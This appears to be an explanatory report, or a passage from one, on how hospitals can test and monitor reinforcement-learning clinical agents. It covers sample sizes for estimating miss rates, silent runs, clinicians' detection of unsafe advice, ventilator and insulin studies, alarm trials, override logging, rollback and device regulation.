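Only real deteriorations count towards $n$, so the confidence interval that Haque and colleagues calculated from all their episodes was too narrow. If a ward has 2 serious deteriorations per 1,000 patient-days, observing 300 of them would take 150,000 patient-days. The two wards Peelen and colleagues studied had 60 beds between them, so this would take almost seven years even if every bed were full. Those wards had roughly 12 escalations of care per 1,000 patient-days, so broadening the definition of deterioration to include them would shorten the test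 to about 25,000 patient-days, or 14 months with every bed full.

If the agent misses one event, the upper limit rises to about $4.7/n$, so supporting the same 1% claim would require about 470 events. Several deteriorations in one patient also provide less evidence than the same number in different patients, because whatever made the agent miss the first may make it miss the next.

Testing the agent in rare groups takes far more data, and the combined result for all patients is no substitute. For example, the confused patients who pull off their sensors account for a tenth of deteriorations. To get 300 events in this group, the hospital would need 3,000 events overall, or 1.5 million patient-days at the lower rate. No single hospital can wait that long. A hospital can instead pool results with others, or report that the agent caught 30 out of 30 events in this group and that its miss rate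 there could be as high as 10%.

These numbers are for an almost perfect agent. The minute-by-minute index that Peelen and colleagues tested caught 58 of 106 escalations, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 45% to 64%. For an agent at this level, it is more useful to compare it with the ward's existing score on the same patients, because the hospital then needs only enough events to show which of the two misses fewer escalations.

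### Running silently

In a silent run, the agent receives live data and chooses actions, but nobody on the ward sees them. This tests the agent on problems that may not appear in tidy historical records, such as readings that arrive late, sensors assigned to the wrong bed, and blood results that the database later stamps with the time of the sample instead of the time staff could first read them. An agent tested on old records may therefore have used a blood result an hour before it was available.

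A one-month silent run on 60 full beds gives 1,800 patient-days. That is plenty for estimating how many alarms staff would receive, but at a rate of 2 serious deteriorations per 1,000 patient-days, it would include only about four. The hospital can therefore reject an agent for raising too many alarms long before it can show that the agent misses few events. It also has to decide beforehand what to do if the silent agent raises its most urgent alarm and nobody is at the bedside. Passing the alarm on to staff would spoil a little of the data, which seems acceptable.

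Silent alarms can also provide a comparison group. A study described in Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* followed 2,740 patients on four units. Staff received real-time alerts from a machine-learning predictor for one group, while the software created alerts for the other group but didn't send them. This let the researchers compare patients who had reached the same predicted risk. But they did not assign patients at random, so the groups could differ in other ways.

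A silent run of a dosing agent shows which doses the agent would have recommended to current patients, but not how those doses would have affected them.

### Whether clinicians catch unsafe advice

Supervised use normally means the agent recommends and a clinician decides. How much this protects patients depends on how often the clinician notices bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested this in 2025 with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward, where a mannequin was the patient and a researcher played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and then saw a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. They asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a machine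 were about to give it automatically.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. For another 9%, they asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have stopped the dose, so about 8% of the unsafe recommendations would have gone through. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. The study's summary compares 92% with 29%, but this makes the doctors' judgement look better than it was, because the 92% includes requests for a senior opinion and the 29% doesn't.

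In practice, unsafe advice should be much rarer than one recommendation in three. If 20 out of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones. Only about one in 18 of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe, and doctors might well become less willing to intervene.

The conditions also made unsafe recommendations easier for the doctors to catch. The doctors had no time pressure, they knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively, and the unsafe doses were extreme. The researchers acknowledge that such doses may have made the doctors look more vigilant than they would be otherwise. A dose that is wrong by a third is harder to spot. The recommendations did influence prescribing, since doctors changed their doses in 46% of cases after seeing one.

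Explanations offered little protection against unsafe advice. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the doctors, showed that they looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but no more at the explanations on it. They also didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors, so a hospital that relies on second opinions needs a senior doctor available at night. When the nurse, following a script, urged doctors to accept unsafe advice, two of the 38 gave in, both junior.

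### Ventilator agents and the problem of agreement

Lee and colleagues' study of VentPilot, published on 1 October 2026, provides the newest evidence from patient records. The agent learned from past treatment and intensivists' preferences to recommend ventilator settings. According to Nonalgorithmic, the study used data from 3,002 adults for development, 283 at Seoul National University Hospital for internal validation and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic for external validation. In a comparison weighted to make the groups more alike, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians, but it measured reward points rather than ventilator-free days.

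Nobody assigned any of these patients to care guided by VentPilot, so a large difference in ventilator-free days could appear even if the advice had no effect. Suppose, for example, that the agent recommends reducing ventilator support for 100 patients. Whether or not clinicians follow the advice, the 60 who are recovering easily will have 22 ventilator-free days and the 40 who are struggling will have 8.

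| | Clinicians did the same | Clinicians did otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering easily | 50 | 10 |
| Struggling | 10 | 30 |
| Average ventilator-free days | 19.7 | 11.5 |

Patients whose care matched the agent's recommendations had 8 more ventilator-free days only because clinicians can reduce support for patients who are doing well. Weighting can correct for this only as far as the records show which patients were struggling. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for clinical evaluation.

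*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, a 2023 study of patients waking from general anaesthesia, similarly found that outcomes were worse the further clinicians' ventilation was from the agent's choices. The same explanation may apply, since a patient in difficulty forces the anaesthetist to do something unusual.

### Insulin trials with real patients

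Two trials from China have gone further and let software guide insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes in hospital. Only one is clearly a test of reinforcement learning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, treated 16 patients in a proof-of-concept trial. Average daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and nobody had a severe low. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe lows could be as high as 17%. The trial also had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway because patients eat regular meals and staff check them several times a day.

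The other trial was randomised and tested a system called iNCDSS. 2 Minute Medicine's July 2025 summary of the trial describes the system as based on artificial intelligence but doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so the result can't be credited to that method. For five days, iNCDSS guided the doses of 75 patients while senior endocrinologists chose the doses of 74 others. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 percentage points in the doctors' favour to 8 points in the system's favour. The trial concluded that the system was no worse than the doctors.

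Adverse events didn't differ significantly either, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 75 patients had suffered a severe low, the true rate could have been up to 4%. Five days is also too short to show whether doctors start accepting doses without checking them.

### Alarms from risk predictors

Ordinary risk predictors have much stronger evidence than any reinforcement learning agent for ward alarms. NEJM Journal Watch reports a trial of a warning system that applies machine learning to nurses' notes. The trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units. The researchers randomised whole units, which makes sense for alarms because a nurse who learns to respond faster to one patient will probably respond faster to others. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 admissions.

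A 2026 study of automatic rapid-response alerts found a larger change in mortality but had a weaker design. The Epic Deterioration Index, a risk predictor built into a widely used records system, recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. At 11 hospitals in New Jersey, software notified the rapid-response team when a patient reached the highest risk category. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the rollout to 18.6% after it. The share of stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

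The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for risk. The later patients were therefore probably somewhat less ill to begin with, and the adjustment may have missed other differences. The improvement also seems too large for the extra rapid-response calls to explain fully. An 18% reduction in the odds would save about 3 patients in 100, while 12 more in 100 had a call, so about one in four of the extra calls would have had to save a life.

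The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the records and automatic notifications. One hospital piloted the system before the others adopted it. In *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, Southwick (2026) quotes Andy Anderson, one of the researchers, on adjusting the alerts to avoid both too many and too few. The hospitals also kept a full response team available around the clock. An agent that raised the same alarms on a ward without such a team might achieve very little.

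When randomisation isn't possible, a hospital can compare patients just below and just above the alarm threshold. These patients are nearly alike, but only those above the threshold set off an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes there is probably due to the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method with the same Epic index on four general medicine units. The method estimates the alert's effect only for patients near the threshold, and it is harder to apply to a reinforcement learning agent whose alarms don't depend on a single score.

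A trial of a reinforcement learning agent for alarms should therefore compare it with a well-run risk predictor, with the same response team answering alerts from both. Better outcomes than on a ward with no automatic warnings would not show that reinforcement learning had added anything.

### Overrides, alarm rates and rollback

Testing continues after the hospital starts using the agent, because patients, staffing and treatment change. Zhao points out that clinicians accept, alter, delay or ignore the agent's recommendations, so clinicians and the agent together form the joint policy that affects patients. The log should therefore record what the agent observed, what it proposed, whether the shield changed the action, what the clinician did and how long they took. It should also give the software version and a brief reason for each override.

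A fall in the override rate from 25% to 2% could mean that the agent has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking its recommendations. Reviewers can tell the two apart by judging a random sample of accepted and overridden recommendations without knowing which ones clinicians overrode.

Alarm rates can reveal a problem within a day. Suppose 60 beds normally produce 12 alarms a day. If alarms occur independently, chance alone would produce 23 or more on about one day a year, so the hospital should investigate a count that high immediately. Two or fewer would occur by chance only about once in five years, so a failed data feed is a more likely explanation. Real alarms are not independent because they cluster in the sickest patients, so the hospital should set both limits from its own silent run.

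Misses accumulate too slowly for this kind of check. At 2 deteriorations per 1,000 patient-days, the same beds have about 11 in three months. Suppose the tolerated miss rate is 2%, and a software update triples it to 6%. The chance of seeing no misses that quarter is still 51%. A rule that triggers a rollback after two misses in a quarter would detect the change only 14% of the time. The hospital therefore has to pool counts with other hospitals that use the same version, and investigate every miss individually instead of waiting for a trend. It must also find misses from a source that doesn't depend on the agent, such as the list of rapid-response calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care.

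Some events should trigger an immediate rollback, without statistical analysis. These include an action that broke a hard limit despite the shield, a mandatory alarm that failed to sound, and serious harm to which the agent may have contributed. Others, such as a gradual rise in overrides on one ward, call for a review first. Zhao also recommends monitoring subgroup results, data quality and the mix of actions. For example, if an agent that used to order blood pressure readings for 5% of patients now orders them for 15%, something has changed, even if outcomes still look normal.

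To be able to roll back an update to the agent, the hospital should keep the previous version ready to run and rehearse the return to manual checks or the old dosing protocol. If the new version has replaced scheduled checks and the ward has cut staff as a result, switching it off may be as dangerous as leaving it on.

Retraining the agent on its own records could also teach it to stay silent for patients like those it had helped, because an alarm that led staff to prevent a deterioration looks false in the records. The log has to link each alarm to the staff's response so that designers can leave such cases out or label them differently.

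### Rules on updating the device

A retrained agent is legally a changed medical device, and regulators would not want to review every new set of network weights in full. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and the expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan could cover retraining an alarm agent on newer data and releasing it only if it meets stated limits on misses and false alarms. It could not cover letting the same agent adjust oxygen, because that would be a new intended use. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

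In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires the independent body that certified a device to approve changes that could affect its safety or performance. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the manufacturer defined in advance and included in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The Act's requirements for AI in medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

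Both systems suit an agent whose policy stays fixed between tested releases. An agent that explored and updated itself on the ward would be much harder to fit into either, because the manufacturer would have to describe and justify in advance changes that depend on future patients. Each new version also needs about 300 events to support a 1% miss rate, unless the manufacturer can show that the update leaves the agent's alarms almost unchanged. The manufacturer can check this with little extra work by running both versions on the same records and having a clinician review every patient on whom they disagree.
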